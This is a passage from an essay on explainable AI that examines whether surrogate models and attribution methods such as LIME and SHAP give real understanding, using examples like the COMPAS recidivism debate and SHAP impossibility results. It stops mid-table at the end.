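2. Its outputs sometimes differ from the original model's.
3. A surrogate with both of these features probably gives no significant understanding of the original.
4. So surrogates give no significant understanding of the models they imitate.

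The first two premises are true of almost every surrogate in use, but they are separate claims. For example, the tree with two linear leaves follows a different procedure from the network for |x| but always gives the same output. Critics disagree about whether the difference in procedure or the difference in output prevents a surrogate from giving understanding of the original.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called in a 2019 paper for an end to opaque models in high-stakes decisions because explanations of them "must be wrong". The reasoning is that an explanation with perfect fidelity could replace the model, so if people still need the model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.

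But an explanation that is wrong in some cases may be right about the case at hand. Rudin's practical advice to use interpretable models instead is harder to answer. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) quotes her finding that opaque models do little better than interpretable ones when the data are structured and have naturally meaningful features. In those cases, a hospital can use an interpretable model and doesn't need a surrogate. The finding doesn't settle what people can learn from a surrogate about a network that analyzes mammograms, because its inputs are pixels, which are not naturally meaningful features.

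Other critics rely on the first premise. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that a surrogate's reasons need not be the actual reasons for the output, or have any causal connection to it. They call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Knoks and Raleigh's *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. Babic and Cohen, two members of that group, later made a legal version of the argument (2023), in which they describe the prevailing explanation algorithms as "insincere-by-design" and often of very little value to legislators.

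In 2019, Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter objected that surrogates resemble scientific models, which differ greatly from the explanations that philosophers and psychologists study. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), sees this resemblance as an advantage. He thinks scientific models help people understand indirectly, and that surrogates can do the same if they are as faithful as possible and their limitations are fully disclosed.

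### Surrogates as idealized models

In 2022, the philosopher Will Fleisher developed this comparison into a direct reply to the objection, accepting its first two premises and rejecting the third. As Knoks and Raleigh summarize his account, a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns. To grasp the explanation, she has to accept it and be able to use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in how changing one thing changes another.

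Scientists learn about such patterns from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant. Its usual derivation treats the molecules as if they exerted no forces on one another. Real molecules do exert such forces, but a student who learns the law still understands something about why a balloon swells as it rises.

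Fleisher finds several benefits of idealization in both science and LIME. One is simplicity, since a person can follow a short linear formula but not a deep network. Another is that an obviously false value can signal that something makes little difference. Setting the forces between gas molecules to zero signals that they hardly affect the pressure, and greying out the background of a photograph signals that it hardly affected the label.

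The third benefit is a sharper focus on one pattern among many. Biologists use a model of repeated exchanges between pairs of vampire bats to explain how the bats' habit of feeding hungry neighbours regurgitated blood could evolve. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both affect evolution, but including them would make it harder to see how sharing is beneficial in the long run. Similarly, LIME ignores large changes to the input, so a loan applicant learns about the effect of a modest rise in income rather than a change she could never make.

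The last two benefits conflict, because one comes from leaving out factors that make no difference and the other from leaving out factors that do. A biologist who assumes an infinite population knows which kind of factor is being left out. A person reading a LIME explanation cannot tell whether a missing word had no effect or had an effect too small to make the list of K words. If K is six, the seventh most important word gets a weight of zero however much it matters.

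### How good is the comparison with the ideal gas law?

Physicists can calculate how far a real gas departs from the ideal law. They write

PV / nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

where v is the volume per mole and B, C and so on depend on the gas and its temperature. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. For carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, B is about −0.1 litres per mole. At ordinary pressure a mole fills about 25 litres, so the next term is about −0.004 and the law is off by less than half a percent. When the same gas is in a half-litre container, the term is −0.2. There the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 49.9 bar, while the van der Waals equation, which allows for the forces between molecules and for their size, gives about 40.

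The same equation shows why the omission is harmless at low pressure. Sullivan points out that adding terms makes the equation as accurate as anyone likes, but the added terms contribute almost nothing under these conditions. The law therefore distorts only factors that make no difference at low pressure, and a physicist can work out when they start to matter.

Her contrasting example is a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model cut off the spread of nitrogen from roads at 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the distortion was later removed. The nitrogen model was a bad idealization because it distorted what people wanted it to measure, not because it contained deliberate falsehoods, which the gas law does too.

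Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher that a surrogate could in principle give some genuine understanding, but they think surrogates are at a disadvantage compared with simplified models of physical processes. Someone who simplifies a physical process usually chooses what to leave out and has some idea of its importance. They argue that nobody knows how a network turns its input into its output, so nobody can say what the surrogate simplifies or when the missing features might start to matter. They consider finding a principled test for oversimplification a crucial task. *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (Knoks and Raleigh 2025) is also about the relation between scepticism and idealization.

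Fleisher responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that scientists also know bats and climates only through imperfect models. They trust those models because they predict well and have other scientific virtues, and he would judge surrogates the same way.

A surrogate's error is easier to measure than that of a model of nature such as the gas law, because anyone with access to the network can run it on any input and find the error exactly. But surrogates usually have no equation like the one above, which predicts the error before anyone measures it. For example, the line g(x) = x, used as a surrogate for |x|, has no error for positive inputs but an error of 2|x| for negative ones. Nobody could predict this from samples between 0 and 1, whereas the error of the gas law grows steadily as the gas gets denser. Knoks and Raleigh claim that people can form no clear idea of what a surrogate leaves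 out. This is right insofar as people usually can't predict the error, but it is too strong for anyone who can rerun the network and measure it.

### Approximation or idealization?

So far, "idealization" has referred to two things that the philosopher of physics John Norton distinguished in 2012. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of a target, and an idealization as another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the target.

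The formula v = 9.8t, with v in metres per second and t in seconds, approximately describes the speed of a stone that has just started to fall through the air. It also exactly describes the speed of a different stone, one falling in a vacuum. Someone who uses only the formula is approximating, while someone who reasons about the stone in the vacuum is idealizing. The second person may carry over other facts about that stone that are false of the real one, such as that its speed never levels off.

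An idealization always supplies an approximation, because one can keep the description and drop the imaginary system. Norton warned that an approximation does not always supply an idealization, because a good approximate description may not belong to any system that resembles the target in other ways.

A surrogate can describe a model's outputs or stand in for the model itself. "Between 0 and 1, the network's output equals x" correctly describes the network. "The network multiplies its input by 1" attributes a property of the surrogate to the network, which adds the outputs of two units. For the depression questionnaire, "a five-question tree gives the same diagnosis for 90% of patients" is an approximation, while "the forest diagnosed you because of these two answers" treats the tree as a stand-in for the forest.

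The rationalization objection applies only to statements of the second kind. Fitting a surrogate shows that its outputs are close to the model's, but any further property needs a separate check. Ptolemy's model of the planets, for example, describes their apparent positions well, including their occasional backward motion across the sky, but it is misleading as a stand-in for the solar system because it puts the Earth at the centre. The philosopher Juan Durán, whom Knoks and Raleigh discuss, compares post-hoc explanations to this model. He requires a formal connection between the surrogate and the network, such as an isomorphism or a similarity. Knoks and Raleigh add that such connections are too easy to find without restrictions on what counts as one.

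Higher fidelity does not always help. The tree with 19 constant leaves approximates |x| with an R² of 0.99, yet its output is always 0.15 between 0.1 and 0.2. Anyone who uses it to check whether a small increase in x changes the network's output will usually conclude, wrongly, that it does not. Adding leaves does not fix this, because every such tree is flat between its jumps, while the network's output rises or falls everywhere except at 0. The tree is still an acceptable stand-in for questions about larger changes. For example, it gives the right increase of 0.5 when x goes from 0.15 to 0.65.

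### Sullivan's tests for an idealization

Sullivan thinks that Fleisher showed what methods like LIME aim for but not whether they achieve it. She proposes evaluating them in four stages. Researchers first state the purpose of the explanation. They then choose and justify a type of idealization that suits this purpose. Next, they turn its ideals into testable rules. Finally, they check whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits.

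For LIME and SHAP she assumes minimalist idealization, which the philosopher Michael Strevens described. A minimalist model keeps the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that don't. She offers three rules for testing this, where b is the opaque model and e is the explanation model:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x |
| elimination | removing any of the features that e treats as irrelevant leaves b's output unchanged |
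| prob | another rule holds with a probability above some threshold |

The map rule requires functional equivalence, so a model that passes it could replace the original. But the rule is too weak in one way, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. The elimination rule is closer to what people want from an explanation. It can succeed for one decision and fail for another, so each decision needs its own test.

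The model of fever and cough from the discussion of SHAP shows what elimination can detect. It outputs 1 only if a patient has both symptoms. If an explanation for such a patient names only the fever, removing the cough changes the output to 0, so the explanation rightly fails the test. Now suppose the model outputs 1 if a patient has either symptom. For a patient with both, an explanation that names only the fever passes, because the output is still 1 without the cough. An explanation that names only the cough passes too. A patient who read the first explanation might wrongly expect the output to change once her fever had gone. Elimination shows that the named features are enough for the output, but not that the output depends on them.

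Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP risk failing as minimalist idealizations. In a comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the opaque model on only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. She doubts that even 80% is enough for a strong claim about causes. She knows of no direct experimental test of elimination, and relies on findings that small changes to inputs, or models built to deceive, can make these methods give misleading explanations. This evidence shows that the methods can fail, but tests on deliberately deceptive models don't measure how often they fail on ordinary ones.

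Her point about purpose seems to me to be the most useful part of the framework, and it needs no such evidence.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have reversed a decision, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed less. Its defenders point out that it cannot be false, because it comes from the opaque model itself. Sullivan replies that it still idealizes, because the method selects only a few of the many counterfactuals.

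Whether the selection is good depends on its purpose. The method should leave out an applicant's gender if she wants to know what she can do, because she cannot act on it. But if she wants to know why the bank refused her, and gender made the biggest difference, leaving it out hides the main reason. The same list of changes can therefore be good advice but deceptive if the bank presents it as an explanation of the refusal.

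As a remedy, Sullivan suggests using several imperfect explanations together, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. She notes that this requires a rule for combining the explanations, and that having several can confuse people. Averaging the SHAP value and the local slope of |x| would not work, because they measure different things and the average would not measure either one.

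### Páez on understanding as an ability

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez argues that surrogates fit neither standard type of idealization. Scientists use Galilean idealizations to make a problem tractable and hope to remove them when better methods arrive. But removing all the simplifications from a surrogate would give back the opaque model it was meant to explain. Aristotelian idealizations, which include Strevens's minimalist kind, keep only the true causes of an outcome. Páez argues that surrogates cannot do this because many different ones fit equally well, and there is no known ground truth to choose between them.

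The second argument is weak. The passage he quotes to support it concerns interpretable models that researchers train on data about the world. A surrogate's ground truth, by contrast, is the opaque model, and a researcher can change an input and see what that model does. The existence of several good surrogates also doesn't show that none of them identifies real difference-makers. In the model that needs only one symptom, one explanation can be the fever and another the cough, and either symptom is sufficient for the output.

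Páez's positive proposal does not depend on this argument. He considers toy surrogates, which are global surrogates simple enough for people without technical training, such as short rule lists and small trees. He also denies that they share their targets' structure, so he locates their value in what people can do with them. For Páez, a person understands an opaque model if she can recognize its main features, tell how they combine to produce outputs, and connect them to things she knows about in the world. The test is whether she can use the model and correctly infer what it would do if the inputs were different. A toy surrogate must approximate the model's performance reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it.

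One of his examples is a random forest that classifies patients as at high or low risk of type II diabetes based on their medications, demographics and diagnoses. A decision tree extracted from the forest shows that the combination of lower cholesterol and less tobacco use significantly affects the classification. Developers can check the tree for mistakes, and patients can see which of their habits affect their classification.

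Two of his other examples, a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial and a set of decision lists for predicting strokes, support a different conclusion. The checklist's inventors used data from 165,000 cases, and a rule with two features, age and previous failures to appear in court, did as well as random forests with 64 features. In both examples, the researchers trained the simple model on the data, not on the outputs of an opaque model. Their success is evidence for Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model from the start, but it is little evidence of whether surrogates help people understand forests.

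Páez calls this kind of understanding non-factive, meaning that it does not require a true representation of the model. However, a patient fails his test if she infers from the tree that giving up tobacco would move her into the low-risk class when the forest would still class her as high-risk. The tree's branches need not match how the forest works, but what the tree implies about the effects of changing the inputs must be mostly true. This is close to what Fleisher means by a causal pattern.

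Páez also holds that local explanations give no understanding of a model by themselves, because someone who varies one input at a time learns only piecemeal correlations. That seems too strong. A person can use the line g(x) = x to answer every what-if question about |x| for positive inputs, and needs no global model if they know where the line stops matching |x|. But local explanations often don't specify which inputs they hold for.

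### From the model to the world

The patient in Páez's example presumably wants a lower risk of diabetes, and a lower score from the forest is useful to her only if her risk falls with it. Páez accepts that a toy surrogate does not supply the missing causal information. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect model and a perfect explanation would not supply it.

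Oh and Jin call a model reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation faithful if it correctly reports what the model does. When both conditions hold, scientists often infer that the world works in the way the explanation describes. Oh and Jin argue that this does not follow, because neither reliability nor faithfulness takes the structure of the phenomenon into account. They support this with three cases.

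Researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest radiographs. The networks did well on held-out images, but the explanations highlighted the left and right markers and the image edges. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the explanations were faithful. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

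The second case is a misleading feature that predicts correctly everywhere researchers can test it. Suppose that in all the hospitals they can test, sick patients always lie on the table differently from healthy ones. A network that detects posture then makes the same predictions as one that detects disease, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. A sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would reveal the difference, but researchers have to know enough about the disease to find or create such an example.

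In the third case, the model gives the right output for every possible input. Suppose some physical process turns x into |x| by squaring it and taking the square root. The two-unit network gets the same result by adding the amount by which x is above zero to the amount by which it is below. A scientist who read a faithful explanation of the network and concluded that the process works the same way would be wrong, although neither the model nor the explanation contains an error.

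Oh and Jin argue that when scientists build known causal structure into a model before training it, that structure comes from the scientists' assumptions, not from the model or its explanation. The model can also still carry out each step in its own way.

Oh and Jin claim that if reliability and faithfulness can both hold when a belief about structure is false, they cannot justify that belief when it is true. This standard is too strict, because it implies that a positive result on a good medical test could never justify a diagnosis, since healthy people sometimes test positive too. A positive result is evidence because it is more common among the sick. Similarly, a reliable model with a faithful explanation could be evidence about the world if training usually produced models that share the world's structure. But neither reliability nor faithfulness establishes how often training does this,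 so Oh and Jin's main conclusion still holds.

They allow a weaker use of explanations, as a source of hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work. Even this use needs support from existing theory or an experiment, because the explanation does not separate real causes from accidents of the data. *Put it to the Test* (2025) reaches a compatible but more hopeful conclusion, arguing that such explanations can contribute to genuine scientific understanding when they are part of a research process and scientists make them testable.

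### What must a surrogate get right?

Fleisher, Páez and Sullivan agree that a surrogate can teach people something despite being false in places, but none of them thinks this excuses every falsehood. A surrogate's users need to know how large its errors are and which inputs it covers, just as physicists know when to stop using the ideal gas law. Rudin could accept this, since her complaint is that people rely on explanations without knowing whether they are right.

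There is also more agreement about dependence on inputs than the debate suggests. Fleisher's causal patterns, Páez's what-if inferences and Sullivan's elimination rule all require the surrogate to be right about which input changes affect the original model's output, but not about the steps in between. For Babic and Durán, this is not enough, because they think the reason for an output includes the process that produced it. Whether such a surrogate gives understanding depends on what someone wants to understand. A loan applicant may need to know only how changing her application would affect the result, while an engineer who wants to repair the network has to know what happens inside it.

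Páez, Sullivan and Rudin also disagree about how far the user's purpose can justify inaccuracy in an explanation. Páez lets the purpose determine how simple a surrogate should be, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. Sullivan lets it determine which distortions are acceptable, but still wants a test that the explanation could fail. Rudin would avoid the question by using an interpretable model wherever one performs equally well.

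The clinic that keeps its forest can test the tree's explanation of a patient's diagnosis. It can change the two answers that the tree picked out, run the questionnaire through the forest again, and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does not, the clinic has given the patient the wrong explanation, even if the tree agrees with the forest about 90% of patients.

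## How can a close approximation give the wrong reasons?

A tree that gives the same output as a forest for 90% of patients can give the wrong reasons for the forest's output in every case. This can happen when two features tend to occur together, because a surrogate can use one of them to reproduce outputs that depend on the other.

### A surrogate that picks the wrong feature

Suppose a bank's loan model approves applicants in the high income band and refuses those in the low one. The application form also asks for a postcode, which the model ignores. An auditor has the decisions and the postcodes, but the bank keeps incomes confidential. The auditor fits a surrogate that approves everyone from the north of the city and refuses everyone from the south. For 1,000 applicants, the two compare as follows:

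| Income band | Postcode | Applicants | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | north | 475 | approve | approve |
| high | south | 25 | approve | refuse |
| low | north | 25 | refuse | approve |
| low | south | 475 | refuse | refuse |

The surrogate matches 950 of the 1,000 decisions, so its fidelity is 95%. A low-income applicant from the south who relies on it will think moving north would get her the loan. To check this, the bank can change the postcode on every application, leave the income alone, and rerun both the model and the surrogate. The surrogate's output changes for every applicant, while the model's changes for none.

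Reporting fidelity for separate groups reveals the problem here only if the groups combine postcode and income band. Fidelity is 95% in each postcode and 95% in each income band, but it is 100% in two of the combined groups and 0% in the other two. An auditor without the incomes cannot form these groups.

Testing the surrogate on applicants outside the usual range has a similar limit. Fidelity drops to 50% on artificial applicants for whom all four combinations of income and postcode are equally common, but someone has to think of varying the two independently. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are over a million combinations. The postcode surrogate would fail Mairhöfer and colleagues' check of whether a surrogate relies on the same variables as the original model, but the auditor again needs to know which variables those are.

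If postcode matched income for every applicant, the surrogate would have a fidelity of 100% and would still use the wrong feature. Many other surrogates would also have perfect fidelity. If high income and north postcodes are coded as 1, and low income and south postcodes as 0, the formula a × income + (1 − a) × postcode gives the right output for every observed applicant, whatever the value of a. Agreement on observed inputs therefore does not show which features the model's output depends on.

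Changing the inputs and rerunning the model can settle whether an approximation gives the right reasons, but this requires access to the model. It can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model's output for such a person may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

### Does COMPAS depend on race?

Nobody outside the company that owns COMPAS can run this test on it. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 10, the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the tool was biased against black defendants.

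Part of the evidence was a logistic regression, a linear model whose output is converted into a probability. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the regression predicted whether each of 6,172 defendants had a low score or a higher one. Its inputs were race, age, gender, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, and ProPublica reported that they were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

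The 45% applies to one kind of defendant. The regression gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score for a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. For a black man of the same age and record, the chance is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% for the white man and 57.3% for the black man, which is 26% higher.

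The regression resembles the postcode surrogate because it includes features that COMPAS does not use directly. According to ProPublica, race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores, and nobody knows at the time of scoring who will reoffend. The coefficient for race therefore describes a gap in scores between defendants who are alike on the other listed factors, not a step in the calculation. The gap could come from questions whose answers vary with race, such as whether a parent was ever in jail, or from factors that the regression handles badly.

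Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued for the second possibility. The company's documentation describes the raw score, from which it calculates the 1-to-10 score, as a weighted sum in which age has a linear effect. If that were true, and if most ages included someone with the lowest possible risk on everything else, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve. On that curve, the general score fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that.

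ProPublica's published regression uses three age bands. Rudin and colleagues concluded that it was invalid because it assumed a linear effect of age, which is incorrect, but the bands have a similar weakness. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the raw score falls by about 0.8 points between the ages of 25 and 45, and the regression treats everyone in that range as the same age. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger than white ones. If that also holds within the bands, the coefficient for race will include some of the effect of age.

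They then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.572 to 0.562, and that of the best of three more flexible methods from 0.520 to 0.506. Because the models were almost as accurate without race, they hypothesized that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

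However, a small gain in accuracy can hide a noticeable gap between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 0.2 points and no other feature accounts for any of the difference. Adding group membership to the linear model would then reduce its error from 0.572 to about 0.563, close to the reported result. For a defendant under 33, 0.2 points is equivalent to between three and four years of age, and whether that is weak is a matter of judgement.

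ProPublica's other main evidence compares scores directly, without a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been scored as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues reply that this comparison ignores age and criminal history, and that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by the same measure. A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. Knowing the COMPAS formula would not settle these disputes, because they are about which differences are unfair.

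The formula would settle what the score depends on. Rudin and colleagues had all four questionnaire items on criminal involvement but none of the 22 on education, work and drug use. They describe COMPAS as using 137 variables, but equivant, which owns COMPAS, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these are not predictors in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers could verify their hypotheses.

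One remedy is to report several surrogates instead of one. Fisher and others, cited by Rudin and colleagues, looked at all the models in a class that approximate COMPAS well and found which depend most and least on race. A wide range between the two is a reason not to trust any single coefficient. But if the class leaves out inputs that COMPAS uses, COMPAS's true dependence on race may lie outside the range.

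The secrecy also affects individuals. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered incorrect information on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not show that it had changed his score, because he could not rerun the calculation with the correct answer.

### When explanation methods disagree

People with full access to a model often apply several explanation methods to it, and the results can conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had encountered disagreements. Almost all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared instead about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

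Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. If one explanation lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and postcode, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

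They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four that use gradients, on models for tables, text and images. One data set listed seven features and a high-risk or low-risk label from COMPAS for each of 4,937 defendants. A logistic regression and a neural network with four hidden layers each predicted this label with 84% accuracy, and two kinds of tree ensemble did so with 82% and 83% accuracy. The four models are in effect surrogates for COMPAS with nearly the same fidelity but very different forms.

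For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods agreed even less on a set of loan applications with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions.

Results for images depended on whether the features were patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

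Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, because complex models are harder to approximate. But methods can also disagree about a very simple model if they measure different things. One version of SHAP preserves the correlations between features when it averages over those not yet included. The loan model's average output is 0.5. For a high-income applicant from the north, adding the postcode first raises the average to 0.95, and then adding the income raises it to 1. In the other order, income accounts for the whole increase. Averaging the two orders gives postcode 0.225 and income 0.275, although the model ignores postcodes. A version that varies the features independently gives postcode 0 and income 0.5. The results differ because the first version measures how well each feature predicts the output, while the second measures how the model uses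 each feature.

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Participants most often chose an explanation because its method had better theory or was more recent (33%), or because it matched their intuition (32%). Intuition is a poor guide because someone who expects postcodes to matter will prefer the explanation that names them, whether or not the model uses them.

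Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. The figure comes from only 14 people, so it is weak evidence about the profession. Two of the 14 proposed using a measure such as fidelity, which would help only if the measure could detect a wrong feature.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes controlling how much explanation methods disagree about a model while training it. This may make the model's explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. This training also produces a different model, so it does not explain one already in use.

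### What SHAP values cannot show

Many people read a positive SHAP value as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. Two small networks show why this can be wrong. They use the same two units as the network for |x|, but combine them differently:

f₁(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

f₂(x) = −ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(−x)

The first network outputs x. The second outputs −x for positive inputs and 3x for negative ones. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, their average outputs are 0 and −1. At x = 0.5 they output 0.5 and −0.5. Both outputs are 0.5 above their network's average, so x has a SHAP value of 0.5 in both. Yet a small increase in x raises the first network's output and lowers the second's.

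Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. A method is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features.

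The theorem also needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user knows only a feature's attribution and wants to tell whether the model's output rises or falls with that feature near some input. Any rule for deciding has a worst-case chance of being right when the output rises, and another when it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two chances add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

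The proof works by changing the model far from the input. In f₂, replacing the 3 with a 1 would raise the average output from −1 to −0.5 and reduce the SHAP value at x = 0.5 from 0.5 to 0, while leaving the outputs for positive inputs unchanged. With a suitable choice of the model far from the input, any local behaviour can be given any attribution.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore added an average-case result and an experiment. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

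In the experiment, researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test cases per data set, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

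The SHAP value of 0.5 is still correct for both small networks, but it is a mistake to use it to answer a question about changing x. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this kind of inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

Their remedy is to query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near some input, a user can try random nearby values and see whether the output changes. If the output's rate of change is limited, enough queries will detect any effect above a chosen size with high probability. They calculate that when ten features vary by 5%, about 20,000 queries would detect an output change of more than 1% over 90% of the time. By their formula, five queries would be enough for a single feature. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied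 together, so this works for a watermark of ten pixels but not for a whole image.

### Explanations that change from run to run

Local explanations can also differ by chance. Páez notes that repeating the sampling can produce a different explanation of the same output. Suppose two words would have LIME weights of 0.30 and 0.29 with unlimited samples, and that each estimate has an independent random error of about 0.02. LIME will then rank them in the wrong order in 36% of runs. With 100 times as many samples, the errors shrink to 0.002 and LIME misranks them in about one run in 5,000.

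Taking more samples or reporting how much the weights vary between runs deals with this kind of instability, but it does not resolve the disagreements between methods. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed, or used far more than the usual number, and the methods still disagreed. An explanation can also be wrong in the same way every time, as with the auditor's surrogate, which would use postcodes on every run.

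Instability can also come from sources other than sampling. Páez cites research showing that adding a constant to all the inputs, which need not affect a model's performance, led several methods to give incorrect attributions. Sullivan points out that people can also make explanations misleading on purpose, and critics argue that current fidelity measures may not detect this.

### Using an interpretable model from the start

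Rudin (2018) argues for designing interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones, and the argument is especially strong for predicting reoffending. Rudin and colleagues cite research that found interpretable models as accurate as opaque machine learning models on several data sets, including the one from Broward County. Some of the interpretable models are simple rules about age and past crimes that a judge could memorize. With such a rule, someone in Rodríguez's position could correct an answer and work out the new score by hand.

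Simple models do not prevent errors in the data. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in California in which someone entered too low a number for a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The defendant was released and killed a bystander before his trial. Someone still has to look for errors like this, although they are easier to find in a short formula.

An interpretable model can also rely on a feature that people consider unfair. If the bank replaced its loan model with a rule about postcodes, the rule would correctly explain every refusal. Applicants could object to the rule, and the bank could not claim that the auditor had misunderstood its model.

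## What must correspond for two explanations to be isomorphic?

The postcode surrogate misled applicants because it matched the bank's decisions but not how the bank reached them. Isomorphism is stricter because it requires an explanation's parts and the relations among them to match those of the original. How strict it is depends on which parts and relations count, which Erasmus and colleagues leave open.

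### Pairing the parts

In mathematics, a structure is a set of things together with some relations or operations on them. An isomorphism between two structures is a map φ that pairs each member of one with exactly one member of the other, leaves nothing unpaired, and preserves the relations. If the first structure has an operation ∘ and the second has an operation •, then for every x and y,

φ(x ∘ y) = φ(x) • φ(y)

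For example, the numbers 1 and −1 under multiplication are isomorphic to the labels "even" and "odd" under addition. The isomorphism pairs 1 with "even" and −1 with "odd". Then −1 × −1 = 1 corresponds to the fact that two odd numbers have an even sum, and the other three combinations match as well. Someone who forgets the sign rule can work it out from odd and even numbers. The opposite pairing is also one-to-one, but it isn't an isomorphism, because 1 × 1 = 1 would correspond to the false claim that two odd numbers have an odd sum.

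The match covers only the operations someone chose to include. For example, −1 is smaller than 1, but odd and even have no corresponding order.

In an explanation of a calculation, the parts are the quantities in the calculation, and the relations are the rules for getting one quantity from others. The two-unit network for |x| computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), then outputs a + b. It is isomorphic to the plain-language recipe if we pair a with the distance above zero, b with the distance below zero, and the network's sum with the recipe's sum.

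### Same outputs, same steps, same effects

People who say that two programs have the same structure may have any of these in mind:

- **Same outputs.** The programs are functionally equivalent.
- **Same steps.** On every input, the intermediate values of one program also match those of the other.
- **Same effects.** If someone changes an intermediate value in one program and makes the matching change in the other, the outputs still agree.

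The network and the recipe match in all these ways. The one-question decision tree for |x| does not match the network in all of them, although its outputs always equal the network's. Written as a branching program, the tree computes B, which is true if x ≥ 0 and false otherwise, then returns x if B is true and −x if B is false.

It is less clear whether the program's steps match the network's. We can work out B from b, because b is zero exactly when x ≥ 0, but we can't recover b from B, since b could be 0.2 or 0.7 when B is "false". The pairing is not one-to-one, so the two are not strictly isomorphic. The program would pass a looser standard that only requires us to be able to work out its values from the network's.

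The looser standard is not enough, because the network does not use b in the way the program uses B. To see this, run both on 0.4, but replace an intermediate value with the one from a run on −0.7:

| Value taken from the run on −0.7 | Output of the run on 0.4 |
|---|---|
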